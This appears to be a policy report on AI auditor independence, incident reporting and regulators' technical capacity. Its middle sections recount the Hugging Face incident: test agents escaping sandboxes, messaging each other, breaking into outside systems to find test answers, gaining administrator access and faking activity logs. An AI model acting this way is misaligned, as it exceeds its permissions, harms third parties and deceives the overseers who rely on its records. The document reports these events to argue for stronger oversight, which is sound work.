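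In October 2026 Rif Saurous, a METR staff member, told a California Senate hearing that auditors are under "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the labs so that the labs will keep working with them, CalMatters reported. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, the legislator who wrote AB 1405, has pointed out that evaluators sign contracts with the companies they assess, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026).

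Auditors can come under pressure because they depend on developers for access as well as fees. *California is deciding who may verify AI*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, reports that METR's investigation of the attack on Hugging Face used about $400,000 worth of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. The investigators used a model from the same family as the ones that took part in the attack. OpenAI's help doesn't mean that METR softened its findings, but a less cooperative company could have made the investigation much harder by refusing the credits. Paying auditors from a central fund would solve this problem only if the fund also covered computing costs and the law guaranteed access.

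Auditors also need employees to speak freely. In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. One of the two also reported that former colleagues were afraid to talk to third parties, which would limit what an auditor could learn, whatever the reason for the dismissals.

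### Taking the choice away from the developer

Illinois, SB 813 and the FRONTIER Act's annual audit rules all forbid developers from making an auditor's pay depend on the result. This prevents the crudest bribe, but a developer can still hire a different auditor the next year. The experts who advised Newsom in November 2026 suggested that California consider having state officials assign evaluations to auditors. Lawmakers in Utah are also looking for a way to avoid this conflict of interest without enlarging the government much.

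Assignment would have to work somewhat differently for AI than it did in Gujarat. Random assignment matters less when there are only four qualified organizations, since conflicts of interest and gaps in expertise may rule out two of them for any given developer. It matters more that the developer doesn't choose its auditor. A national body could assign each auditor for a fixed term of perhaps three years, long enough to learn the company's systems, and bar it from an immediate second term so that the prospect of renewal wouldn't influence its audits.

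Central payment would be easy to apply to AI developers. Each developer could pay into a fund according to its size, and the fund would pay the auditors. Anthropic proposed a similar arrangement in June 2026, asking for government or pooled funding to keep evaluators financially independent of any one developer, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). Anthropic also wanted evaluators to be generally free to publish their concerns, apart from confidential information. This would help against soft pressure, because a developer could not hide a bad report.

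Repeated checks are harder to copy from pollution audits. An engineer can go back to a chimney and measure the smoke again. Someone can also recheck whether a developer ran a test on the date it gave, but two honest auditors may disagree about whether its precautions are adequate. Checks will therefore do more to keep auditors honest about compliance than about adequacy, and independent assignment is most valuable for judgments of adequacy. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce earlier findings. Officials should use this power at random as well as after an incident, because an auditor that can predict the checks can prepare for them.

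A government that assigns auditors to developers could give the toughest auditor to a company it dislikes and the easiest to one it favors. Assigning auditors by a published rotation would limit this, as would requiring officials to explain any departure from the rotation.

Even an assigned auditor may hope to work for the developer later. An early version of AB 1405 barred auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after an audit, and from auditing a company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law forbids them to seek or accept a job with the client only while they are taking part in the audit. It also bars auditors with relationships that would impair their independence, but an auditor could still start discussing a job with the client days after finishing the audit. The longer ban was better because the labs are the obvious next employers for auditors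 in this field.

### Why use private auditors at all

After results like Gujarat's, a government might prefer to send its own inspectors, though they can be lenient too, as the state bank examiners were. The case for private auditors is that they can hire better and move faster. They can recruit a specialist within weeks and change their methods between one model and the next, while a public agency may have to wait for the legislature to provide money. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verification organization could also subcontract part of an assessment, for example to a group that understands pathogens, while remaining responsible for the whole.

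One objection to audits is their cost. If an audit costs $5 million a year, that is less than 1% of annual revenue for any developer covered by the Illinois law. The FRONTIER Act covers some companies with much lower revenue. A company that earned just over $50 million in three years would spend nearly 30% of that revenue on audits, but the audits would equal at most 1.5% of the $1 billion or more it must have spent on AI to be covered. Audits are therefore affordable for companies that can raise money to train frontier models, though a simpler first audit might be fairer to the smallest of them. The public costs are modest. State officials estimated that the 2025 version of the AB 1405 registry would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025).

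The lack of a settled standard is the more serious objection. In a letter about AB 1405, the California Chamber of Commerce and three technology groups wrote that the field of AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" and lacked standard procedures and rules of professional conduct. When California then began writing rules for designating auditors, the Business Software Alliance (2026) called this premature because the state had not yet decided which uses of AI needed an audit. Both complaints have some basis, but accepting both would postpone audits indefinitely, because nobody could require audits until a profession existed or organize the profession until someone required audits.

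Illinois has sensibly set a date, 2028, for its audit requirement to take effect. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argues that the delay gives auditors and developers time to prepare, and that the requirement will create demand for the expertise. The first audits will probably be uneven. This is tolerable for a compliance audit because a poor one leaves the public about as well off as before, as long as officials don't treat a clean report as evidence that a model is safe.

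The Business Software Alliance prefers companies' own risk management programs and impact assessments to outside audits. These are useful and cheap, but they leave the developer judging its own work. Lawmakers have repeatedly found audit requirements easy to drop. California's legislature removed an annual audit requirement from SB 53 before passing it, and New York removed one from the RAISE Act during negotiations.

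### National licenses and state readers

Illinois requires only that an auditor have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. State officials could clarify this by issuing guidance on what counts as an adequate audit, as the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights recommends. Otherwise, a developer will decide who is competent, and the attorney general could sue if it chooses badly.

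California's agency must consider an applicant's technical staff, methods, conflicts of interest and independence. The Business Software Alliance complained that SB 813 sets no minimum experience and doesn't require anyone to validate an applicant's methods. The statute does lack both requirements, but the agency can add them when it writes the rules. Newsom has ordered state agencies to speed up work on both laws, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). His advisers want the state to be able to revoke licenses.

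The FRONTIER Act has the most demanding licensing rules. An applicant would submit a plan describing how it would assess a developer and keep its methods up to date. The Under Secretary could grant a license only after finding every part of the plan adequate, and would have to revoke it if technology made the methods obsolete. A verifier would also lose its license if a model it had verified turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and recommended a sufficient fix that the developer failed to carry out. Verifiers would therefore have a strong reason to report problems in writing. However, an administration that disliked the requirement to hire a verifier could delay it by licensing nobody, because the requirement wouldn't take effect until a year after the Under Secretary licensed the first verifier with room for clients.

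Licensing auditors should be a national function if Congress is willing to do it properly, because few people have the skills and one assessment can serve the whole country. Suppose 100 people in the United States can do this work, and each assessment takes ten of them half a year. Assessing six developers once would take 30 person-years. If five states each required a separate assessment by an organization they had licensed, the total would be 150 person-years, more than all 100 people could do in a year. The states could avoid this by accepting one another's licenses, but auditors would then apply in whichever state was easiest, much as companies choose where to incorporate. TechNet, which opposed SB 813, noted that Ohio and Connecticut were already pursuing different schemes.

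States still need the reports, so that someone outside the national licensing office can notice if that office is doing its job badly. The FRONTIER Act would guarantee state attorneys general who opt in only redacted copies of the assessments. Attorneys general who thought a redaction was too broad could ask the Under Secretary to review it within 30 days. The reports would also be exempt from federal freedom of information requests, although developers would have to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

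It would be better to let a few cleared state officials read the full report. California's November proposals would give state regulators unredacted findings, according to UA.News. Each extra copy adds to the risk of a leak, so the most dangerous details, such as a working method for bypassing safeguards, could stay at the national body, where state officials could read them.

Illinois has already written a clause that fits this division. Its emergency management agency can let a developer comply with a federal law or guidance document instead of the state act if it finds the federal standards substantially equivalent. One national audit could then satisfy Illinois, though the state would still decide whether the audit was good enough. Until a federal system exists, Illinois could accept auditors that California has designated and avoid the expense of running its own licensing program.

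### From a finding to action

An audit report is only useful if someone has to respond to it. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verification organization would report at least every six months, sending each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time so that the developer could not negotiate the wording of a finished draft before the government saw it. The developer would then have 14 days to describe what it planned to fix, and the verifier would have seven more to say whether the plan was adequate. But the bill itself does not require the developer to carry out the recommendations. The Under Secretary would decide by regulation when corrective action is mandatory, and that decision would largely determine how strong the system is.

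If a verifier determined that a model's weak safeguards posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce as soon as practicable and within 72 hours, so that the Secretary could consider an emergency order. The deadline runs from the verifier's own determination, so a verifier that saw alarming evidence but hesitated to upset a major client could take two weeks to decide and still comply. The bill is stricter with developers, which must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours of learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it happened. Congress should apply that test to verifiers too. For less urgent violations, the verifier could choose whether to tell the Attorney General and participating states, which again leaves it exposed to pressure from the company that hired it.

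The annual compliance audit is slower and less open. The developer receives the report first and then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted version. The bill is unclear about whether the Under Secretary would see the full report, because one clause provides for a redacted copy and another for the full text of anything a developer publishes with redactions. Officials in Illinois also receive a redacted report. A company should not control what the regulator reads in an audit of whether that company kept its commitments.

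### Who answers for a bad audit

The FRONTIER Act would largely prevent people harmed by a model from suing the auditor that approved it. A licensed verifier would be immune from lawsuits over a catastrophe involving a model it had assessed, unless someone could prove by clear and convincing evidence that its willful misconduct caused death or serious injury. A business that lost $2 billion in a cyberattack could not sue the verifier, even if the verifier had lied.

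Some immunity is reasonable because a nonprofit with $20 million in assets can't pay for a $1 billion disaster, and the threat of ruin might keep cautious organizations out of a field that has too few of them. But the bill should not protect deliberate lies about property damage any more than lies about injuries. If lawsuits can't hold verifiers accountable, the licensing office has to do it.

That office may find it hard to use its strongest penalty. When the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002 after the Enron scandal, large companies were left with four major auditors instead of five. A government with only four licensed AI verifiers would also hesitate to lose one, and the verifiers would know it. Smaller penalties are more believable. Since the bill requires a named lead assessor to certify each report, the Under Secretary could bar that person from leading assessments for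 a few years without closing the organization. Fines tied to the fee would also work. In California, an auditor that breaks the rules of AB 1405 can lose its registration, and the state can refer the case to the attorney general.

The developer should stay responsible for its model whatever the auditor concludes. An early version of SB 813 would have had courts presume that a developer had taken reasonable care if an approved private body had certified its model, according to CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). That would have given developers a strong reason to seek certification from the most lenient body. The final law makes an audit relevant to a lawsuit but not conclusive. The Business Software Alliance worries that even this will push companies to buy audits to protect themselves in lawsuits. Even then, developers would have to convince a judge or jury that the audit was credible, which gives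 them at least one reason to prefer a strict auditor.

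## Assigning incident reporting and response

An annual audit comes too late when a model is already breaking into someone's computers. Handling such an incident involves several tasks, with deadlines ranging from minutes to years.

| Job | How soon | Best placed |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Minutes | Developer, with the victim as a backup |
| Containment | Minutes to hours | Developer for the model, victim for its own systems |
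| Notice | Hours for the victim, one to three days for the government | Developer |
| Public warning | Hours to days | National body, though the victim or developer may speak first |
| Investigation | Weeks to months | National investigator with no power to punish |
| Penalty | Months to years | Regulator or attorney general |

### The attack on Hugging Face

In the spring and summer of 2026, OpenAI was training and testing new models in sandboxes, isolated computing environments meant to limit what a model can reach. Agents running on these models found ways onto the internet and left messages for one another. In July, some agents taking a very hard test of hacking skill looked for the answers on other companies' systems and broke into Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to. About 700 agents took part, according to Mission Local.

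Most of the dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the internet without permission |
| July 5 | OpenAI opens a security incident after an outage, makes repairs and later resumes testing |
| July 9–13 | Agents attack outside systems, including Hugging Face's |
| July 16 | Hugging Face discloses an intrusion by an AI agent |
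| July 19 | An OpenAI security alert flags unusual activity |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects the activity to the Hugging Face intrusion |
| July 21 | OpenAI discloses its role |
| August 26 | OpenAI publishes a technical report, and two outside research groups publish their own |

KQED reported that Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut it down itself, days before OpenAI made the connection. Accounts differ on how OpenAI found out. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says OpenAI claims to have learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI wrote in August that its own alert started the investigation and that it then notified Hugging Face. The difference could matter legally because reporting deadlines usually run from discovery.

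### Detection and containment

Hugging Face's investigators reconstructed about 17,600 actions by the agents between July 9 and 13, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. At that average rate, roughly 150 an hour, a government office that took a day to respond would have allowed about 3,500 more actions. Only the developer can watch its own sandboxes and stop a run immediately, so it has to do both.

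OpenAI had its own reasons to stop the agents, which had gained administrator access to one of its research clusters by July 19. But a developer that wants to stop an attack may still monitor its agents poorly. California alleges that on September 20, after OpenAI had tightened its security, another agent escaped its sandbox and used an outside chatbot. OpenAI detected this within minutes, but the run didn't stop automatically and continued for two hours until human reviewers intervened.

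An automatic pause would have closed that gap, but false alarms make pauses expensive. Suppose a monitor raises 20 false alarms a week and each one idles $50,000 worth of computing. The developer loses $1 million a week and time against its rivals, so it will be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive. A national body can't respond within minutes, but it can test the alarms in advance and set a minimum sensitivity.

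According to Engadget, the monitoring duty that OpenAI has asked California to adopt would cover conduct that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. That would include the attack on Hugging Face, but it might not include agents taking over an abandoned website that holds nothing confidential, even though that also shows that a sandbox has failed.

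### Why California did not require a report

Of the three state frontier laws, only SB 53 was in force in July. All three define a critical safety incident the same way, and most of the definition requires actual harm. The exception is a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, which counts only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to produce it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk.

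Nobody was hurt in the July attack, so only the deception clause could apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, found it debatable whether the attack met any of the clause's conditions, and thought the increase in catastrophic risk would be the hardest to show. On August 10, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services told legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. On August 26, the evaluator METR, which OpenAI had allowed to investigate, reported that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. The faked logs are evidence of the deception the statute describes, but they don't settle whether the attack increased catastrophic risk.

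Officials therefore need to investigate an incident to decide whether the law entitles them to a report on it, even though that report might be what prompts an investigation. Arnold and Llerena rightly object to this circularity. Even a required report would contain very little. The Illinois law requires a developer to give the date, a short description, the reason the event qualifies and whether it involved internal use, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Officials could not tell from this how hard the sandbox was to escape or how long the developer took to regain control.

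A spokesperson for California's emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. The concern is reasonable because minor reports could overwhelm a small office, but a law can avoid this without waiting for injuries. It could require prompt notice whenever a model enters an outside system without permission. A developer can often establish this from its records without deciding whether the model was being deceptive. Escapes that stay inside the developer's own network could go into the summaries of internal risk that large developers already send California every three months. Arnold and Llerena also favor periodic reports for most events, and a simple notice followed by a fuller report where speed would interfere with repairs.

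### What starts the clock

If a developer had discovered the attack on July 13, and every law below had been in force and covered it, the reporting deadlines would have differed by almost two weeks.

| Rule | Deadline | Date due | Recipient | Does an intrusion without injury count? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, in force | 15 days | July 28 | Office of Emergency Services | Only under the deception clause |
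| New York, from January 2027 | 72 hours | July 16 | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Only under the deception clause |
| Illinois, from January 2027 | 72 hours | July 16 | Emergency management agency and attorney general | Only under the deception clause |
| EU code of practice | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach | July 18 | AI Office and national authorities | Possibly |
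| FRONTIER Act, as introduced | 72 hours | July 16 | Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Probably |

California and Illinois shorten the deadline to 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The voluntary EU code allows 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. Its shortest deadline, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, is two days. A 48-hour deadline would have fallen on July 15, the only date in this example before Hugging Face told the public.

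None of these deadlines would have made OpenAI act faster. It connected the attack to its own agents on July 20 and disclosed its role on July 21, before either a 72-hour report (July 23) or a 15-day report (August 4) would have been due. But if even a 15-day deadline had run from the signs its staff saw in late May, the report would have been due by mid-June, more than three weeks before the attack.

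The event that starts the reporting deadline therefore matters more than the deadline's length. In Illinois, the deadline starts running when a developer learns facts that support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. A developer that monitors poorly will learn fewer facts and have less to report. A monitoring duty with its own penalty would address this. The law should also treat a developer as knowing what the staff who run and secure its models know, even if they haven't told anyone senior. OpenAI wrote that the leaders who handled the July 5 incident didn't know about the message board or understand the significance of the agents' communication, although another team had noticed some of this activity weeks before.

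### Who should receive the report

The offices that receive incident reports have different strengths. California's emergency office has experience coordinating disaster response. New York's new office will also review developers' frameworks, so it can compare an incident with what the developer promised. In Illinois, the attorney general also gets a copy of the report, which speeds up enforcement but gives the developer's lawyers a reason to keep the report vague.

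The proposed federal Under Secretary could compare reports from every American developer and notice when two developers have the same weakness. Europe's AI Office can do something similar for developers that sell there, and it can demand more information.

Incidents also cross borders. California alleges that OpenAI's agents gained access to foreign government databases that store sensitive health information, and IBTimes UK lists Australian government websites among the systems involved. A national government has regular channels for warning its allies, which a state emergency agency generally lacks. Arnold and Llerena note that some state laws restrict agencies from sharing what developers tell them about using models internally.

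One national body should therefore receive the first report and pass it to the affected states immediately. The states could accept that report as meeting their own reporting requirements, so a developer would not have to file three versions while it is still containing the attack. Until Congress creates such a body, the states could agree on a common form and a 72-hour deadline.

The developer should notify the victim before it reports to any agency. The state frontier laws require developers to report to the government but don't require them to warn a company attacked by their model. Hugging Face's announcement on July 16 alerted its users, but only OpenAI had records showing where else its agents had been. With that information, a national body could privately warn other companies with the same weakness and give them time to fix it before making the details public.

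### What developers disclose without a duty

Where no law requires developers to report an incident, they decide whether to disclose it. In early September, Reuters reported that OpenAI's agents had hijacked a dormant German wiki that spring, and that company officials knew but chose not to disclose it. OpenAI replied that the episode wasn't a security incident and resembled behavior it had already reported, according to CNA's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain*. The company acknowledged some other incidents only after outsiders had made them public.

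On September 16, OpenAI published a policy for disclosing cases in which its models depart from their instructions or goals. Any employee can flag a case, and safety staff decide whether to publish it. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, the company aims to release straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases have no fixed timetable, and OpenAI said the attack on Hugging Face would have been one of them. The policy therefore sets no deadline for the kind of incident the public most needs to hear about. Complex cases may involve other companies that need time to make repairs, but a short notice without technical details would rarely interfere with that work.

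The policy is still an improvement. ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents* reported that OpenAI admitted its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". The company released six cases with the policy, the oldest from October 2025, and warned that they don't show how often such behavior occurs.

Other developers have had similar incidents. Anthropic said in July that its Claude models had broken out of tests and entered the systems of three outside organizations, and Meta later disclosed an intrusion of its own. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had also entered real companies' systems during tests. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents*, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI all reported incidents months after they happened. Mission Local found that SB 53 didn't cover the Anthropic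 and Meta cases either.

By mid-October the European Commission had also reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. Bloomberg reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the AI Act's exemption for research puts such testing outside the Commission's authority.

### Why rivalry keeps companies quiet

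Suppose a developer expects to lose $20 million in sales to rivals if it discloses an incident. If it stays quiet, there is a 25% chance that someone else will expose the incident, in which case the developer will lose the same sales and pay a fine. With a fine of $1 million, silence costs an expected $5.25 million, so the developer stays quiet. The fine would have to exceed $60 million for disclosure to cost less. If the chance of exposure rose to 50%, a fine of just over $20 million would be enough. Protecting employees who report problems can raise the chance of exposure, and so encourage disclosure as much as a much larger fine would.

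Part of the $20 million loss comes from being the only company to disclose. If three developers each have ten incidents a year and only one publishes them, customers will think it is the most dangerous of the three. Arnold and Llerena warn that companies that volunteer information will face more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. If all three had to report, customers could see that their records were similar. If mandatory reporting cut the loss from $20 million to $4 million, a fine of just over $12 million would make disclosure worthwhile even with only a 25% chance that a concealed incident would be exposed.

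Published counts would also have to be adjusted for how much each developer tests and how hard it looks for problems. A company with 30 incidents in 3 million hours of agent activity has half the rate of one with 10 incidents in 500,000 hours. If customers saw only the totals, they would penalize the company that tests more.

Developers benefit from sharing incident reports with each other even if the public never sees the details. A laboratory that learns how a rival's agents escaped can check its own sandboxes the same day. Each company gives up a little by revealing its own failures but learns from everyone else's. A voluntary exchange could easily break down, because a company can read the others' reports and contribute nothing. A legal duty to report, with the national body distributing the lessons, would prevent this.

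### California's suit and the size of the penalties

On November 16, Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC under California's public nuisance and unfair competition laws. He alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about its precautions. His office says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents. It says the company answered subpoenas with some public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications.

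According to IBTimes UK's report on the complaint, OpenAI had disclosed 27 such incidents by the time of the suit. If both figures are right, the public knew about no more than a third of the incidents. The larger figure doesn't mean that the agents carried out 80 successful attacks, and California has yet to prove its claims in court.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI lab has identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). He said the company had published detailed technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and dealt constructively with the attorney general's office.

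California is seeking civil penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two defendants, the total would be $400,000, which is trivial for a company of OpenAI's size. The total could be much larger if the court counted violations differently, for example by treating each misleading statement as a separate violation. The state also wants OpenAI to give up profits from the practices the state calls risky and to change how it operates. A court order to change its testing would probably affect the company more than the penalties would.

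A federal penalty of up to $1 million a day for late reporting would pass $400,000 in less than ten hours. If a developer hid an incident for 90 days, the penalty could reach $90 million. In the example above, with a 25% chance of exposure, the expected cost of silence would then be $27.5 million, more than the $20 million loss from disclosure. Unlike a flat fine, a daily penalty also gives a developer that has already missed the deadline a reason to report before the amount grows.

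The suit may still discourage disclosure. California drew partly on OpenAI's own published reports to make its case, according to NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*. Lawyers at other developers could reasonably conclude that their companies should publish less. But the state can't ignore reckless testing just because the company later described it in a blog post, and the state also accuses OpenAI of withholding information. Aviation regulators faced a similar problem fifty years ago.

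### How aviation separates learning from punishment

On December 1, 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Washington Dulles airport descended too early and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had narrowly avoided the same mountain on the same approach. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA's.

The FAA set up a program in 1975 to collect reports of near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA, which can't punish them, took over collecting the reports in 1976. Its staff remove names and other identifying details before sharing the lessons with the industry. If a pilot breaks a rule unintentionally and files a report within ten days, the FAA will generally waive the fine or suspension, though it may still record the violation. The protection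 doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

A separate body, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates accidents. It can compel evidence but can't fine anyone or write safety rules. Manufacturers and airlines contribute technical staff to its investigations, but the board controls the work and decides what caused the accident. Courts hearing lawsuits for damages can admit the board's factual findings as evidence, but not its conclusions about the cause. People can therefore help the board find out what happened without having its conclusions used against them in those lawsuits. The FAA and the courts decide on penalties separately.

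AI needs both kinds of body. An engineer who sees an agent testing the limits of its sandbox could report it to a neutral office, as a pilot reports a near miss. The signs at OpenAI in late May were this kind of warning. The state laws protect some employees who report catastrophic dangers or violations, but an early sign of trouble may not be a catastrophic danger or a violation.

Confidentiality would be harder to provide than in aviation. Removing names works when there are hundreds of thousands of pilots, but a detailed report from one of five frontier developers may identify the company, and perhaps the team. The neutral office could protect people by delaying the release of details and combining similar cases, but it could not promise a company anonymity. Legal protection for the person who files the report is more realistic.

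The outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows why an independent investigator needs legal powers. The nonprofit research groups METR and Redwood Research could examine only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, according to Mission Local. That left out the signs in May and the days when OpenAI discovered what had happened. At OpenAI's request, they also agreed not to assess how well its safeguards had worked, how far its security had failed or how well it had responded. Their report was still valuable on how the models behaved. But a public investigator would need to ask what the company knew and when, and shouldn't need the company's permission.

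In 2022 the US Department of Homeland Security set up a Cyber Safety Review Board, modeled partly on the National Transportation Safety Board, to study major hacks. The board couldn't compel companies to provide evidence, and in January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed its members while they were investigating Chinese intrusions into telephone networks. A similar board for AI would need subpoena power, members with fixed terms and some independence from the department that promotes the industry.

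State attorneys general could keep their power to punish under this arrangement. Fifteen states demanded that OpenAI preserve evidence about the July attack, according to The Next Web. If each ran its own technical investigation, the same engineers would answer fifteen sets of questions. A national investigator could establish the facts once and share them with the states, leaving each attorney general to decide whether the developer had broken that state's law.

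A developer that reports on time should get a lower penalty for an honest mistake, but no protection for reckless testing or for hiding what it knew. Courts could exclude the report as evidence while still allowing prosecutors to use the underlying logs and messages. The developer would then gain nothing by leaving a damaging fact out of its report, because prosecutors could still find it in those records.

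## Building technical capacity at each level

Subpoena power would be of little use to a national investigator whose staff couldn't read an AI agent's logs. The bodies that might do the other jobs have similar problems. As of late 2026, most are small or new, and some have lost their leaders.

### What each function needs

| Function | People | Equipment and access | Legal power | Money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
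| Evaluation | Machine-learning engineers; weapons and hacking specialists | Computing power, secure rooms, unreleased models | To demand access | Large and steady, since one hard test can take months to build |
| Stopping a model | A few engineers and lawyers, always on call | Test results and a secure line to each developer | To issue and enforce orders | Small but permanent |
| Overseeing audits | Audit and risk specialists | Full audit reports | To license, assign and remove auditors | Moderate; fees can cover it |
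| Investigating incidents | Security investigators | Logs and secure storage | To compel evidence | A reserve for large incidents |
| Local preparedness | Network technicians and emergency planners | Backups and spare equipment | Emergency powers | Modest in each place, but needed in thousands of places |

A body that lacks one of these may get little use out of the rest. The United States has very good testers but gives them little money, while the EU can compel developers to cooperate but has too few staff to use that power widely.

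### Staff and budgets in 2026

| Body | Staff | Money | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Probably a few dozen | $10 million a year, plus about $5 million from a loan | July 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | More than 100 technical staff | Roughly $80–90 million a year; another £120 million announced | May to October 2026 |
| EU AI Office | About 145, some 36 of them on the most advanced models | No public figure | July to August 2026 |
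| California Office of Emergency Services | No public count of AI staff | No public figure for AI work | December 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act office | First full-time employee, plus help from its parent department | No public figure; can charge developers | September 2026 |

CAISI received $10 million for fiscal 2026, the same as in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports an additional $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. The British institute has almost six times CAISI's funding and more than three times its staff, according to the same article. By October the Trump administration had renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, though the pending bills use the old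 name.

The June 2026 House draft by Obernolte and Trahan would have given CAISI $300 million over three years. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that the draft would also have given CAISI many more duties, including licensing auditors and receiving incident reports. The FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced in July, would move those duties to a new Under Secretary, and it is unclear whether the $300 million would go with them. A separate bill, H.R. 9363, would write CAISI into law and give it $20 million a year.

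Obernolte thinks CAISI will need closer to $100 million. He withdrew an amendment for that amount because, he said, nobody could yet know the right figure. Transformer reports another obstacle, a House rule that keeps such bills within a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, currently $20 million. If each specialist costs $500,000 a year, including salary, computing and office space, $20 million would pay for 40 people and $100 million for 200. Even if a bill authorizes the money, Congress still has to provide it in a later spending bill.

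Britain has been quicker to provide funding. HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026) promised the institute another £120 million in October, without specifying the number of years. According to Professional Security's *Budget comments*, the same budget gave £40 million to a new National Agentic Security Unit, which will investigate and respond to incidents involving rogue agents.

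*EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that the EU unit supervising the most advanced models had 36 people when its powers took effect in August. If ten developers each released three models a year that needed review, the unit would have about one person per model, and the same staff would also have to answer complaints and investigate incidents. The unit and its counterpart for regulation and compliance had 71 people in total, and Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* reports that the Commission expects to add about 40 posts to the two units during 2027. The advocacy group Pour Demain has recommended at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

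The first full-time employee of New York's office, Marc Gilman, previously ran compliance at an AI security company. He can draw on staff at the Department of Financial Services, who already know how to build a team for an unfamiliar technology. The department's acting head told legislators that it had tripled its virtual-currency team and collected more than $200 million in enforcement actions (Asrow, 2026). Gilman's office needs that kind of skill to review frameworks and follow up on late reports, but it would need different, more expensive staff to test a frontier model.

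### Ten teams or one

A testing team of 30 people at $500,000 each would cost $15 million a year, about CAISI's entire budget. If ten states each built such a team, they would need 300 specialists and $150 million a year, and much of the teams' work would overlap. Three hundred specialists is up to three times the technical staff of the British institute, one of the largest such bodies in the world.

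For the same $150 million, the country could have a national team of 150 ($75 million) and two independent teams of 30 backed by groups of states ($30 million in total), with $45 million left for extra computing power and secure facilities. It would need 210 specialists instead of 300, which matters because specialists are probably scarcer than money.

CAISI's troubles in 2026 are a good argument for the two extra teams, though they may look wasteful. In April the White House removed CAISI's new director, Collin Burns, after four days. His successor, Chris Fall, left about three months later, and the head of CAISI's parent agency has filled in since, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. In June the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments of models. The Office of Senator Budd's *CAISI Letter* (2026) shows that a Republican senator questioned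 the White House about the reports of that order within the month. By November the White House had asked CAISI officials to report informally to one of its own offices, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

Some people quoted in that article fear that politicians will now soften CAISI's findings to suit the industry. Others think that working closer to the president could bring the center more influence and money. The second group has a point about influence, because CAISI tested Anthropic's models days before the June halt and its results seem to have had little effect on the decision. But a center that gains influence this way also becomes easier for politicians to direct, so the public has more need for a second source of findings.

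A second team can also find weaknesses that the first one misses. Transformer noted that OpenAI's published report on GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's on Mythos and Fable list several found by the British institute and none found by CAISI. CAISI may have reported its findings privately. Still, Americans have been relying on a foreign government for a second evaluation, and that government can lose its access to unreleased models.

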